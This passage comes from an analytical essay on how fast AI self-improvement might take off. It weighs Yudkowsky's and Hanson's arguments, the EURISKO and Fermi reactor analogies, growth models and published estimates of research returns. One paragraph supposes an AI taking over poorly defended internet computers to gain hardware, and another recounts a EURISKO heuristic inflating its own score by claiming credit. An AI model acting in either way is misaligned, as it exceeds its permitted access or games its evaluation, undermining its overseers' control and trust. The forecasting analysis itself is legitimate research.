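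Hanson also objected to the comparison because useful genes could not pass from early humans to chimpanzees, so only humans benefited from them. Among humans, however, innovations spread by imitation and conversation, which limits how far the first group to have one can pull ahead. Yudkowsky answered that people could not install an AI's improved thinking algorithms in their own heads, and Hanson asked why other AIs couldn't. This was their dispute over locality again, and it doesn't settle how fast AI as a whole would improve.

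### Farming, writing and specialised work

Farming is a second example of a cascade, with better evidence for the individual steps. In Yudkowsky's account, farmers who settled and produced regular harvests began to trade regularly, which led to records of debts and then to writing. Surplus food and cities also allowed some people to specialise.

Archaeology supports part of this. The earliest known writing, from Mesopotamia a little over 5,000 years ago, consists largely of accounts. But farming did not reliably lead to writing. People in New Guinea farmed for thousands of years without it, and the Incas ran an empire with records kept on knotted cords. In China, the earliest substantial body of surviving texts concerns divination rather than debt. Farming may have made writing possible, but whether and when it appeared depended on other conditions.

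Yudkowsky's claim about the effects of specialisation is more speculative. He suspected that one person who spends a lifetime thinking about a subject contributes more to it than a hundred farmers who occasionally wonder about it. He also doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much useful thought. Both ideas are plausible, but he did not measure either one.

Even in Mesopotamia, some 6,000 years passed between the first farms in the region and the first writing. A cascade can therefore transform the world even if each step takes longer than any hard or soft takeoff. Arguing from this example to a week-long takeoff requires separate evidence that an AI's steps would be short.

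### EURISKO

A much closer precedent for a self-improving AI comes from the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. In the 1970s he wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics by following *heuristics*, or rules of thumb about what to investigate next. AM started from set theory and rediscovered concepts such as prime numbers, but then it stopped making new discoveries. Lenat and Brown wrote in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983) that AM apparently stopped because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the new fields it reached. It had seemed straightforward to solve this by having the program explore heuristics as one more field.

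Lenat built EURISKO to change its own heuristics, including those it used for changing heuristics. It began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and later arrived at "investigate cases close to extremes". Lenat tried it on problems ranging from number theory to chip design. He also used it to design fleets for Traveller, a game of space combat, and it won national competitions two years in a row, as White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. The organisers had changed the rules between the first year and the second.

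EURISKO had a good deal of help from Lenat, who left it running overnight and in the morning sometimes removed errors and unpromising heuristics or added new heuristics. One heuristic wrote its own name into the records as the creator of other useful heuristics, which raised its score and made the program use it more often, though it was no better than before.

Yudkowsky called EURISKO more recursive, in an important sense, than either humans or natural selection. In 2008, he thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. But its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements, and eventually Lenat could not push it any further. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight. EURISKO modified itself blindly or by following simple rules, which is a slow way to search a huge number of possible heuristics.

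Lenat had a different explanation. AM had benefited from a lucky match between mathematics and the programming language AM was written in, so small changes to a mathematical concept often produced another meaningful one, while small changes to a heuristic tended to break it. Lenat said that most of the conceptual effort behind EURISKO had gone into a language that let heuristics modify themselves usefully. In the same abstract, Lenat and Brown concluded that finding the right way to represent new knowledge was a serious bottleneck. They said they were trying to make EURISKO extend its own vocabulary. Lenat later turned to Cyc, a long project to give a computer a vast store of common-sense knowledge.

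Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible and told Yudkowsky he should at least explain why he thought it was wrong. Yudkowsky replied with the titles of five of his earlier posts. The disagreement was part of their broader dispute over content and architecture. EURISKO's failure is consistent with either a lack of knowledge, which would support Hanson's view, or a lack of insight, which would mean that one good idea might suddenly restart progress.

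Nobody ran the experiments that might have decided between them. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich wrote that AM succeeded as AI but failed as method, because nobody did follow-up studies of why it worked and why it stopped. Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed AM, though he credited Lenat with trying to explain its problems when most researchers moved on. EURISKO was even harder to study, because Lenat kept its code private and few outsiders saw it run. Enthusiasts found the code in a public archive in November 2023, after his death, and anyone can now run seveno4's copy of *EURISKO*. A researcher could leave it running without Lenat's morning corrections, or give it more starting knowledge, and see whether it stops in the same place.

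### Engelbart's tools

Hanson proposed another test case, Douglas Engelbart, who is best known for inventing the computer mouse. Engelbart wanted to use computers to augment human intellect, which he defined, in a passage that the physicist Michael Nielsen (2015) quotes, as making people more capable of approaching, understanding and solving complex problems. He imagined a team that would build tools, use them to build better tools, and so on. Hanson asked why, if compounding improvements in tools can carry one project past the rest of the world, they didn't do so for Engelbart.

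Yudkowsky answered that the tools didn't help with most of the work. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated by a factor of ten how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%. Writers would still have to think of good sentences and arguments, and no software could rewrite the parts of the brain that do this. Yudkowsky wrote that things might have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own work 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%.

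Yudkowsky suggested that computers had made office workers only 10% more productive since 1950. Hanson doubted this, and Yudkowsky replied that the relevant number was the gain people could reinvest in making still better tools.

A commenter argued that Engelbart had more or less succeeded. Engineers could not lay out a chip with two billion transistors without the previous generation of chips, so computers were already helping to build better computers, though the feedback ran through the whole industry instead of one laboratory. Yudkowsky thought it silly to equate this with an AI that leaves human society behind. He was right that they differ, but the commenter was right that computing kept improving. Engelbart's project therefore shows how hard it is for one group to get ahead of everyone else by building better tools, not that improvement in computing stopped.

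### Were the explanations available beforehand?

Yudkowsky explained both failures decades after they happened. On his account, Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough. EURISKO was more recursive than anything before it, so he chose a lack of insight as the explanation instead. With five sources of discontinuity to pick from, a person can always find one that a failed project lacked. To predict which projects will take off, a forecaster needs something that can be measured in advance.

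In Engelbart's case, somebody could have made such a measurement by timing how long writers spent retyping and correcting pages. The result would have put a limit on how much time better editing could save, so a careful sceptic could have given Yudkowsky's explanation in the 1960s.

EURISKO is less favourable to him. He wrote that its failure should not surprise anyone, since it did not start with human-level intelligence. But people could measure a program's insight only by waiting to see whether it kept making discoveries. AM's failure was a warning, yet Lenat, who knew AM better than anyone, had expected the problem to be easy to fix.

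A reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* made a similar complaint about the reactor example. Fermi had used a model to predict, before the experiment, which layer of uranium would make the reaction self-sustaining. The reader thought Hanson's growth model put him, rather than Yudkowsky, in Fermi's position. Another reader disagreed because Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, but added that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either and had argued only that a takeoff was plausible. Yudkowsky later tried to make the question more precise in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He identified the key issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

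### Many routes or many conditions

Several weak arguments can together make a strong case if any one of them would be enough. Yudkowsky thought this was true of his T-shirt slogans, which he called "to some extent disjunctive". He quoted a remark that lawyers avoid offering a jury several alternative motives for a murder, even though it is more likely that at least one of the motives is right than that any particular one is.

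Suppose someone gives each of the five sources of discontinuity a 20% chance of being enough to cause a fast takeoff by itself. If the five are independent, the chance that none is enough is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one is enough is 67%. If either all five are enough or none is, that chance is only 20%, the same as for a single source.

Yudkowsky's arguments are probably only partly independent of one another. His slogans about the steep upward slope and about brain volume both rely on comparing humans with chimpanzees, so a flaw in that comparison would weaken both. The routes may also share a practical requirement, such as an AI being able to improve without long waits for experiments or new chips. Suppose this requirement has a 40% chance of being met and, if it is met, each of the five routes has an independent 50% chance of working. Each route then has a 20% chance overall,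 and the chance that at least one works is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 39%. Adding more routes with the same requirement cannot raise that chance above 40%.

Alexander Kruel, a critic of the Singularity Institute, focused on such shared requirements. *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* (Kruel 2011) responded to a draft paper that compared an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets, since it too could come about by many paths. The draft cited the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman for the claim that people underestimate the probability of such events. But the same research found that people overestimate the chance that several conditions will all hold, so it doesn't help decide which description fits AI.

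Kruel gave the example of predicting that Mary will buy something at the supermarket. The prediction sounds safe because she might go for food, a drink, or a coffee machine. But whatever her reason, she also needs money, the supermarket has to be open, and Mary has to be a person rather than a dog. Kruel argued that the many routes to a dangerous AI similarly all assume that general AI is possible and that it can improve itself explosively.

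Kruel was right that a long list of routes doesn't make a shared assumption any more likely. But it doesn't follow, as he then argued, that defining these terms precisely would uncover more and more conditions and lower the probability as the list grew. "The supermarket is open" can become "the staff have arrived, the lights are on and the doors are unlocked" without becoming any less likely, because the other conditions are nearly certain once the staff have arrived. Multiplying the three probabilities as if they were independent would give too low an answer. Kruel himself quoted Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, as saying that any prediction can be made to sound like the product of indefinitely many conditions.

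Commenters called the choice between disjunctive and conjunctive a false dichotomy, because the same claim can be written in either form. One asked for the actual conditions, spent ten minutes listing four, and gave each of the first three at least a 98% chance. A later post, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, lists premises that must all hold, including fast and therefore dangerous self-improvement. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, needs only three steps: people build computers with at least human intelligence, the computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent, and this transforms the world. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gives all three together a 51% chance. Only the second step concerns the speed of takeoff, so a person can doubt that all three will happen without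 expecting any takeoff to be slow.

### From single cases to frequencies

The human case shows that a process without foresight can produce minds that transform a planet. It gives almost no information about how often this happens. Anyone who asks belongs to a species produced this way, so they would find one success in their own past whether such successes were common or one in a billion.

Single failures are about as uninformative. If half of all serious attempts at self-improvement took off, two failures in a row would still happen a quarter of the time. EURISKO's failure refutes the claim that a program able to rewrite its own rules will necessarily keep improving. But EURISKO ran on the computers of the early 1980s and contained very little knowledge, so its failure is weak evidence about systems that have far more knowledge and can do research themselves.

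## Mathematical models: does recursive improvement leave room for a slow takeoff?

There are too few historical cases to show how often self-improvement takes off, but a mathematical model can show which conditions would make it fast or slow. Yudkowsky thought hardly any conditions would make it slow. On 2 December 2008, a week before his claim about weeks and centuries, he argued that a process that feeds back into itself should either die out or grow explosively.

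Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting interest. Someone who puts $100 into a bond at 5% a year and spends the interest collects $250 over fifty years. If she reinvests the interest at the same rate, she gains $1,047. Reinvesting changes the equation from y = mt to dy/dt = my, whose solution is exponential growth. Yudkowsky expected an AI that rewrites its own thinking to create many such feedback loops at once. If each improvement led to too few further improvements, progress would soon peter out. Otherwise it would accelerate explosively, or "go FOOM". A takeoff lasting years would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns to fall between these two outcomes, a narrow gap he called the soft takeoff "keyhole".

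He didn't think smooth growth in the past counted against his view. Natural selection improved brains at a roughly steady or rising rate, and people with those brains have increased their knowledge roughly exponentially. In both cases, what did the improving stayed almost the same, which would not be true of an AI that improves itself. He also asked why diminishing returns should stop an AI near human level rather than far above it.

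The wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* collects these passages. Its author recalls other AI safety researchers saying that people who try to model takeoff mathematically typically get a soft one, which is odd if only a narrow range of conditions would produce that result.

### The multiplication factor

Yudkowsky's simplest model uses only the multiplication factor k. If k is below one, the chain of improvements dies out. His example is an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. A compiler written in the language it compiles can be run on itself. Normally this helps only once, because the faster compiler still applies the same optimisations. But if the compiler searches for optimisations until it runs out of time, a faster version finds more. If the first round makes it 20% faster and the gains are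 proportional to its speed, the second round brings the total to 24% and the third to 24.8%. Each extra gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2 and the total never exceeds 25%.

His example of a k above one was Fermi's 1942 reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. In the reactor, k was the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that went on to split another, and Fermi expected it to reach one between the 56th and 57th layers. After adding the 57th, his team slowly pulled out a rod that absorbed neutrons. The radiation rose and then levelled off after each pull. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radiation would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing by a factor of about 16,000.

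In that final run k was 1.0006. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that at 0.9994 the reaction would have died away. The example shows how a very small change in a regular process can have a huge effect. One reader replied that Hanson had no reason to dispute this, and the example doesn't show that an AI's k will be above one.

### Delayed neutrons

The reactor is also an example of an explosive process that grew slowly. According to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, about 0.6% of the neutrons from splitting uranium come out late, when the fragments break down further. Prompt neutrons, the ones released immediately, gave a k of only 0.9946, so the reaction could not sustain itself without the late ones, and their delay slowed its growth. If k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second, and Fermi's fourteen doublings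 would have taken 1.4 seconds.

A slow step could limit an AI's progress in the same way. Suppose each improvement leads on average to 0.9 more a day later, through changes to code, and to another 0.2 after a three-month training run, so k is 1.1. If all of these followed within a day, the rate of improvement would double about every week. Because some have to wait for training, it doubles about every fourteen weeks, and ten doublings take almost three years. But if the quick changes alone had a k of 1.1, the training runs would make almost no difference, because the AI could keep improving without waiting for them.

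Judging how fast an AI might take off therefore requires knowing whether the loop still grows without its slow steps. In Yudkowsky's scenario for an intelligence explosion, the AI is "prompt critical" in this sense because it can rewrite its software or get access to more servers without first building chip factories. He also pointed out a limit of the analogy, which is that an AI or its developers, unlike uranium bricks, would look for ways to avoid or shorten a slow step.

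He also described how an AI could cross the threshold suddenly. Suppose an AI is improving so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years, and it then gets 10,000 times as much computing power by renting computers or taking over poorly defended ones on the internet. Even if this made it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the fifty years would become five. Each later improvement would also run on all the new hardware, which might lead to more improvements and raise k. This depends on the AI making good use of extra hardware; Yudkowsky said he would not fear Lenat's Cyc, for example, even on a computer the size of the Moon.

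### Objections to the keyhole

In the same post, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody could calculate the course of a hard takeoff, because there would be jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and recursion would magnify even small ones. Phil Goetz, a commenter, thought this undermined the keyhole claim too. He argued that if nobody could make quantitative predictions, Yudkowsky could not say that a takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months.

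Yudkowsky answered that predicting exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go is a different and harder problem than estimating the size of the region, or keyhole, it would have to pass through to hit Earth. This is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency. But astronomers can estimate the keyhole's size because they know the law of gravity, and they can compare it with the measured uncertainty in the asteroid's orbit. Yudkowsky had no growth law for AI and no range for its constants, so he had no way to measure the keyhole for a slow takeoff. Another commenter correctly suggested that a lower limit on growth would be enough to make FOOM inevitable, but did not offer one.

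In 2016 Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to a case where the keyhole is easier to define, the five-game match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. He wrote that he would be most surprised if the winner took only three games rather than four or five. DeepMind had chosen the date in advance, so it would have been a coincidence for the program to be almost exactly as strong as Lee that week. AlphaGo won four games to one. This is some evidence that AI can pass through the top of the human range quickly. However, human researchers had designed the program, so the result doesn't show what happens when an AI does the research.

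A later reader criticized the equation itself. In dy/dt = my, the constant m can take any value, so the doubling time can be a day or a century, and no particular value of m separates fast growth from slow. The reader asked why nobody had tried to estimate m.

Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if the equation is dy/dt = m·yᵖ. Growth is exactly exponential only when p is 1. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and below 1 it takes more. Since p could take infinitely many values, it would be strange for it to be exactly 1 after a change as large as computers taking over research. But a takeoff doesn't have to be exactly exponential to be slow. If p is 1.1 and the first doubling takes three years, growing a thousandfold takes 22 years, even though growth keeps accelerating. The speed also depends on m, and a wide range of values may allow a slow takeoff.

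The value of m might also start low because, as another commenter noted, even a very intelligent AI will depend for a while on people to build its parts. The keyhole argument does not cover that period.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

By 2013 Yudkowsky was asking for the kind of estimate his critics had wanted. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine smarter than any human could design even better machines, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky treated this as an open quantitative question. He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who saw the key issue as whether a given increase in intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down a curve for how much improvement it expects from a given amount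 of cognitive work, so that people could see which curves are inconsistent with history.

He described three positions. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below one because results grow only with the logarithm of the work. Suppose an AI invests 1,000 units of work and gets back the natural logarithm of that number, or 6.9 units. If it reinvests those as well, the total return rises by less than 0.01 units. Millions of copies of a brilliant scientist would then accomplish only slightly more than a single copy.

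In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is just above one, as it seems to have been for the world economy. Any single AI contributes little compared with billions of people, and growth speeds up gradually as AI labour gets cheaper. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would eventually double every one to twelve months. The keyhole argument was supposed to make such a middle course unlikely, but here Yudkowsky gave a reason for it, which is that a world full of intelligent people who reinvest what they discover has grown roughly exponentially for decades.

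In support of the "intelligence explosion", he argued that people have never been able to reinvest the gains from farming, science or computers in larger or faster brains, while an AI could reinvest in the equivalent. He also argued that the returns don't shrink very quickly, because evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified, and it concerns natural selection rather than engineering. If it is right, it is evidence against the logarithmic fizzle, but it is still consistent with anything from slow combustion to an explosion.

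### A growth equation

Economists already had an equation for how research turns into progress, and people have since applied it to AI. Let A be the level of AI software. Doubling A means that the same computers can run twice as many equally good AI researchers, or do something just as useful for research. If E is the amount of research effort, then

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

The constant c sets the overall pace. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With fixed effort and β above zero, the percentage growth rate falls as the software improves.

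*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses this form and stresses that the key question is how E grows with A. The simplest assumption is that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, so doubling A doubles E. Replacing E with A gives

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β)

so the growth rate rises over time if λ is greater than β. The returns parameter r is λ/β. If research effort grows by 7% a year and software by 14%, r is 2. Since λ − β equals β(r − 1), each doubling takes 2^(−β(r−1)) times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

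The table shows how long ten doublings take, a roughly thousandfold improvement, when β is 1.

| r | First doubling takes six months | First doubling takes one week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15 years | 7 months |
| 1 | 5 years | 10 weeks |
| 1.4 | 2 years | 27 days |
| 2 | 12 months | 14 days |
| 3 | 8 months | 9 days |

The starting pace matters as much as r. If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold improvement takes most of a year even when r is 3. When r is 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the same improvement takes only seven months if the first doubling takes one week.

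These figures are a problem for Yudkowsky's claim that takeoff will last less than a week or more than a century. If the first doubling takes six months, the total can't be less than a week, and it exceeds a century only if r is below about 0.3. Every higher value puts takeoff in the range between, which he thought was a small target. If someone spreads probability evenly over values of r from 0 to 3, a takeoff of one to fifty years gets about 52% when the first doubling takes six months, and 19% when it takes a week. No evidence supports spreading r evenly, and a different spread would give different numbers. But under either assumption about the first doubling, the target is far from negligible, and it is much larger when the process starts slowly.

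The equation doesn't fully support "fizzle or explode" either. When r is between 0 and 1, progress slows down but never stops, unlike the compiler's progress, which had a ceiling of 25%. A process that is technically fizzling can therefore be a soft takeoff. Explosive growth can also begin slowly. With an r of 2 and a first doubling of six months, the first ten doublings take almost exactly a year, and all later doublings together take less than nine hours. No physical process can do this, but the example shows how the same takeoff could last a year if timed from the start of the first doubling, or a few hours if timed from the end of the tenth.

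In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, λ − β is 0.39, so A has to double about 8.5 times for the growth rate to rise tenfold. That rise would take 23 months if the first doubling took six months, and less than four weeks if the first doubling took a week.

### Estimates of the returns parameter

Applying the equation requires a value for r. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated r from the history of algorithms by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, the typical algorithm for large problems improved by about 28% a year over several decades, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. This gives an r of 4, which they recommend taking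 with "an especially large grain of salt".

Most of their other figures come from the research group Epoch. For image recognition, it measured effort by counting the authors of relevant papers.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |
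| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson considered image recognition the most relevant of these, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's preliminary work suggested a value at least as high for large language models. Eth and Davidson reasoned that efficiency figures leave out some kinds of progress. Counting better ways of using a model after training might double r, and counting new capabilities might double it again. This brought their best guess to between 1 and 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly, whereas their scenario holds it fixed.

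Nobody measured either doubling or the later reduction, though these adjustments are large enough to change the conclusion. The final range has the critical value of 1 in the middle. The image recognition figure also describes the computing power needed to train a system, while the simplest version of the feedback loop depends on the power needed to run it. Eth and Davidson gave reasons to expect training and running efficiency to improve at similar rates, but acknowledged the mismatch. They estimated a 30% to 60% chance that software progress would keep accelerating on fixed hardware if people didn't deliberately slow it down.

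They also had to guess the starting pace. They estimated that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months. A company with enough computing power to train a leading system can run hundreds of thousands of copies afterwards, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. If each copy worked as well as a top researcher, the doubling time might drop to a month or two. But the first fully automated researchers may be far less efficient. If an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts, though that number would rise as the software improved.

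Their formula differs slightly from the one behind the first table. They in effect assume that λ is 1, so β is 1/r, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the last. This makes the durations less sensitive to high r and more sensitive to low r. Starting from a doubling time of six months, ten doublings take 16 months instead of 8 when r is 3, and 27 years instead of 15 when r is 0.7.

If the first doubling takes one month, as in their illustration, ten doublings take a little over three months when r is 2, but 85 years when r is 0.5. Their best guess therefore covers almost everything from a fairly hard takeoff to an extremely soft one, and doesn't show that takeoff will be slow. However, the entire range lies between a week and a century, so someone who accepts the model and these values has to reject Yudkowsky's antiprediction.

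The value of r cannot stay above 1 forever. Eth and Davidson expect it to fall towards zero as software approaches the limit of what fixed hardware can do. They doubt that this limit is just above human ability. They estimate that the brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood. Developers used close to 10²⁶ to train the largest AI systems of early 2025. If brains can learn so much with so little computation, AI software probably has a lot of room to improve.

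### Compute bottlenecks

A serious objection to the assumption that doubling A doubles research effort is that researchers need computing power to run experiments. A million new AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for the same computers.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and computing power contribute equally to research at first, and then labour grows while computing power stays fixed. If σ is 2, a hundred times as much labour produces 30 times as much research, and research can keep growing without limit as labour is added. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double the amount of research. If σ is close to zero, extra labour adds almost nothing.

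A low σ would make takeoff very slow. If extra labour adds nothing, automating research doesn't raise the starting pace, and better software doesn't increase the effective research effort. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so ten doublings take 511 years. Progress would then depend on how quickly people could build more hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI research and got two opposite answers. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so self-improvement could accelerate without more hardware. Their alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and gives a σ of about zero. They had limited data on research compute and wages, and they plan randomised trials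 to improve the estimate. Until then, the choice between the models depends mainly on whether researchers need experiments close in size to the largest systems.

Eth and Davidson argue that limits on computing power for experiments may not prevent AI progress from accelerating. With more efficient algorithms, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same hardware can run more of them. Small experiments can also help predict how larger models will behave. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Large numbers of automated researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on methods that need little computation.

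But they acknowledge that experiments may have to grow with the systems to stay useful. If the best system is far beyond today's, experiments on models the size of GPT-3, from 2020, may reveal very little about it. Developers would then use the efficiency gains to run larger experiments instead of more of them. This is how Whitfill and Wu's alternative model arrives at a bottleneck. Growing hardware may also have made past progress easier by letting researchers pick the obvious improvements at each new scale, and fixed hardware would offer no new scales to explore.

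More recent models divide the loop into smaller parts. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), better algorithms help produce further algorithms directly, and also indirectly by making AI systems more capable of research. The indirect route can weaken if people still have to do part of the work, or if there isn't enough data or enough computing power for experiments, training or running the AI researchers. Improving one part of the loop may do little while another part is holding it back, and a single value of r doesn't capture this.

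*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that let the same hardware do more AI research from improvements that reduce the share of tasks only humans can do. Its model treats the tasks as complements, so a surplus of one kind of work can't make up for a shortage of another. If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, for example, running twice as many AI researchers doesn't speed up those tasks. The simple assumption that effort grows in proportion to A therefore doesn't hold until research is fully automated. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it can't show whether these would prevent an explosion.

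### Training time

Training a new system takes time even with enough hardware, and the most powerful systems train for months. If each generation has to wait for a run that long, training slows recursive improvement much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor.

Unlike the neutrons, training runs can get shorter. Eth and Davidson note that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. They can't also use that part to build a better system, so progress accelerates less than it otherwise would. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they will fit into eight months. Davidson estimated, using a simple model and related analysis, that retraining would make the time from full automation to strongly superhuman AI one to three times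 as long. Tripling that time would matter a great deal to someone with four months to prepare, but it wouldn't make a hard takeoff last decades.

### Staying in the keyhole on purpose

All these calculations treat r and the starting pace as facts about technology, but people can also influence them. Eth and Davidson agree with Yudkowsky that growth would be very unlikely to stay exactly exponential by accident, but they suggest people's reactions might keep it that way. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many countries tightened restrictions when infections rose and relaxed them when infections fell, which kept the average number of people each patient infected close to one for long periods. If governments and companies similarly hold AI research back when it seems too fast and push it forward when it seems too slow, its growth could hover around a steady rate.

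A nuclear reactor's power grows at a controllable pace only while k is between 1 and about 1.006, because 0.6% of the neutrons are delayed. A random pile of uranium would probably not fall in this narrow range, but operators routinely bring reactors into it because they understand the reaction and can adjust the control rods. For AI, Eth and Davidson propose that companies commit to avoiding systems that would speed up software progress beyond a set limit, such as five times its recent pace, unless they have specific precautions in place. Companies would have to measure that pace much better than they do now and slow down before doubling times became too short for people to react.

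## Base rates for the speed of a transition

The estimates of r are consistent with a takeoff of a few months or of many decades. A base-rate argument avoids estimating r by using the speed of comparable changes in the past. The forecaster takes a base rate from a reference class and adjusts it for anything unusual about the new case. For example, a family planning a new kitchen could add up the days needed for plumbing, wiring and tiling. Or they could ask ten neighbours how long their kitchens took, find that the average was nine weeks, and add a week because their own walls are crooked. Forecasters call the first method an *inside view* and the second an *outside view*.

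People have used outside views to argue for both fast and gradual takeoff. Past changes in world economic growth suggest that the next one could be extremely fast, while the history of individual technologies suggests that sudden jumps are rare.

### Hanson's growth phases

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output, the earliest for two million BC. Most came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who derived them from population estimates. This method is reasonable for most of history, when people lived close to subsistence and extra output mainly supported a larger population.

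Hanson found that three phases of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, fit the estimates with an average error of 1.7%. For comparison, he added the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

| Phase | Doubling time | Speed-up over the phase before | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | – |
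| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 15 days |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 9 days |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times | 16 days |

The last column is the forecast. If a new phase speeds up growth as much as one of the earlier phases did, its doubling time will be 6.3 years divided by 150, 250 or 140.

In Hanson's model, industrial growth is still accelerating towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, a pace world output has never reached. The model treats the observed doubling time of about 15 years as part of a long transition from farming that is only half finished. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives a simpler version, in which a 60- to 250-fold speed-up would cut the 15-year doubling time to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, and his range fits a starting point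 of 6.3 years much better.

Hanson also estimated that if the next transition is as gradual as the industrial one, output will begin to double every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. He observed that each earlier transition took much less time than the economy had previously needed to double. The transition to farming took a few thousand years, compared with a previous doubling time of 250,000 years, and the transition to industry took a few centuries, compared with 900 years. The current doubling time is 15 years, so the next transition should take much less than that.

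The estimate depends heavily on the unit of time, as it did for spread-out priors. Both economic transitions lasted centuries or longer, which suggests an extremely soft takeoff if the next transition takes a similar number of years. If it instead takes a similar number of doubling times of the old economy, the same history suggests a takeoff of a few years. Hanson uses doubling times, which is sensible because a faster economy can probably reorganise itself faster, but the historical record alone doesn't show that this is the right unit.

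Hanson argued that AI could start a new growth phase, but that improving a single sector could not. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so machines that could replace most human labour would affect nearly everything. By contrast, even radical nanotechnology would only lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was under 10% of the American economy. Hanson's forecast depends on this inside-view argument because the growth series contains no information about computers.

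### How little three transitions can constrain

The three speed-ups are similar in size. If they are random draws from one bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a standard 90% prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from about five days to five weeks. This interval is narrow for a forecast from three cases, and it depends on including the step from growing brains to growing economies. Hanson acknowledged that brain size does not translate directly into output. Without that step, the same calculation gives an interval from about 16 hours to more than seven months.

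Even this assumes that history divides into the phases Hanson chose. He also fitted a sum of four exponentials, which splits the industrial era into two phases, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years. This version fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%. But because the two recent speed-ups are only about 15-fold and 4-fold, it implies a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

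Hanson's published forecasts changed accordingly. In June 1998, Hanson announced a possible doubling time of between one month and four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998). By May 2000 the paper emphasised a doubling time of about two weeks and said that the economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. A later version, quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, said only that the economy "could see" such a change. In the abstract for that version, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

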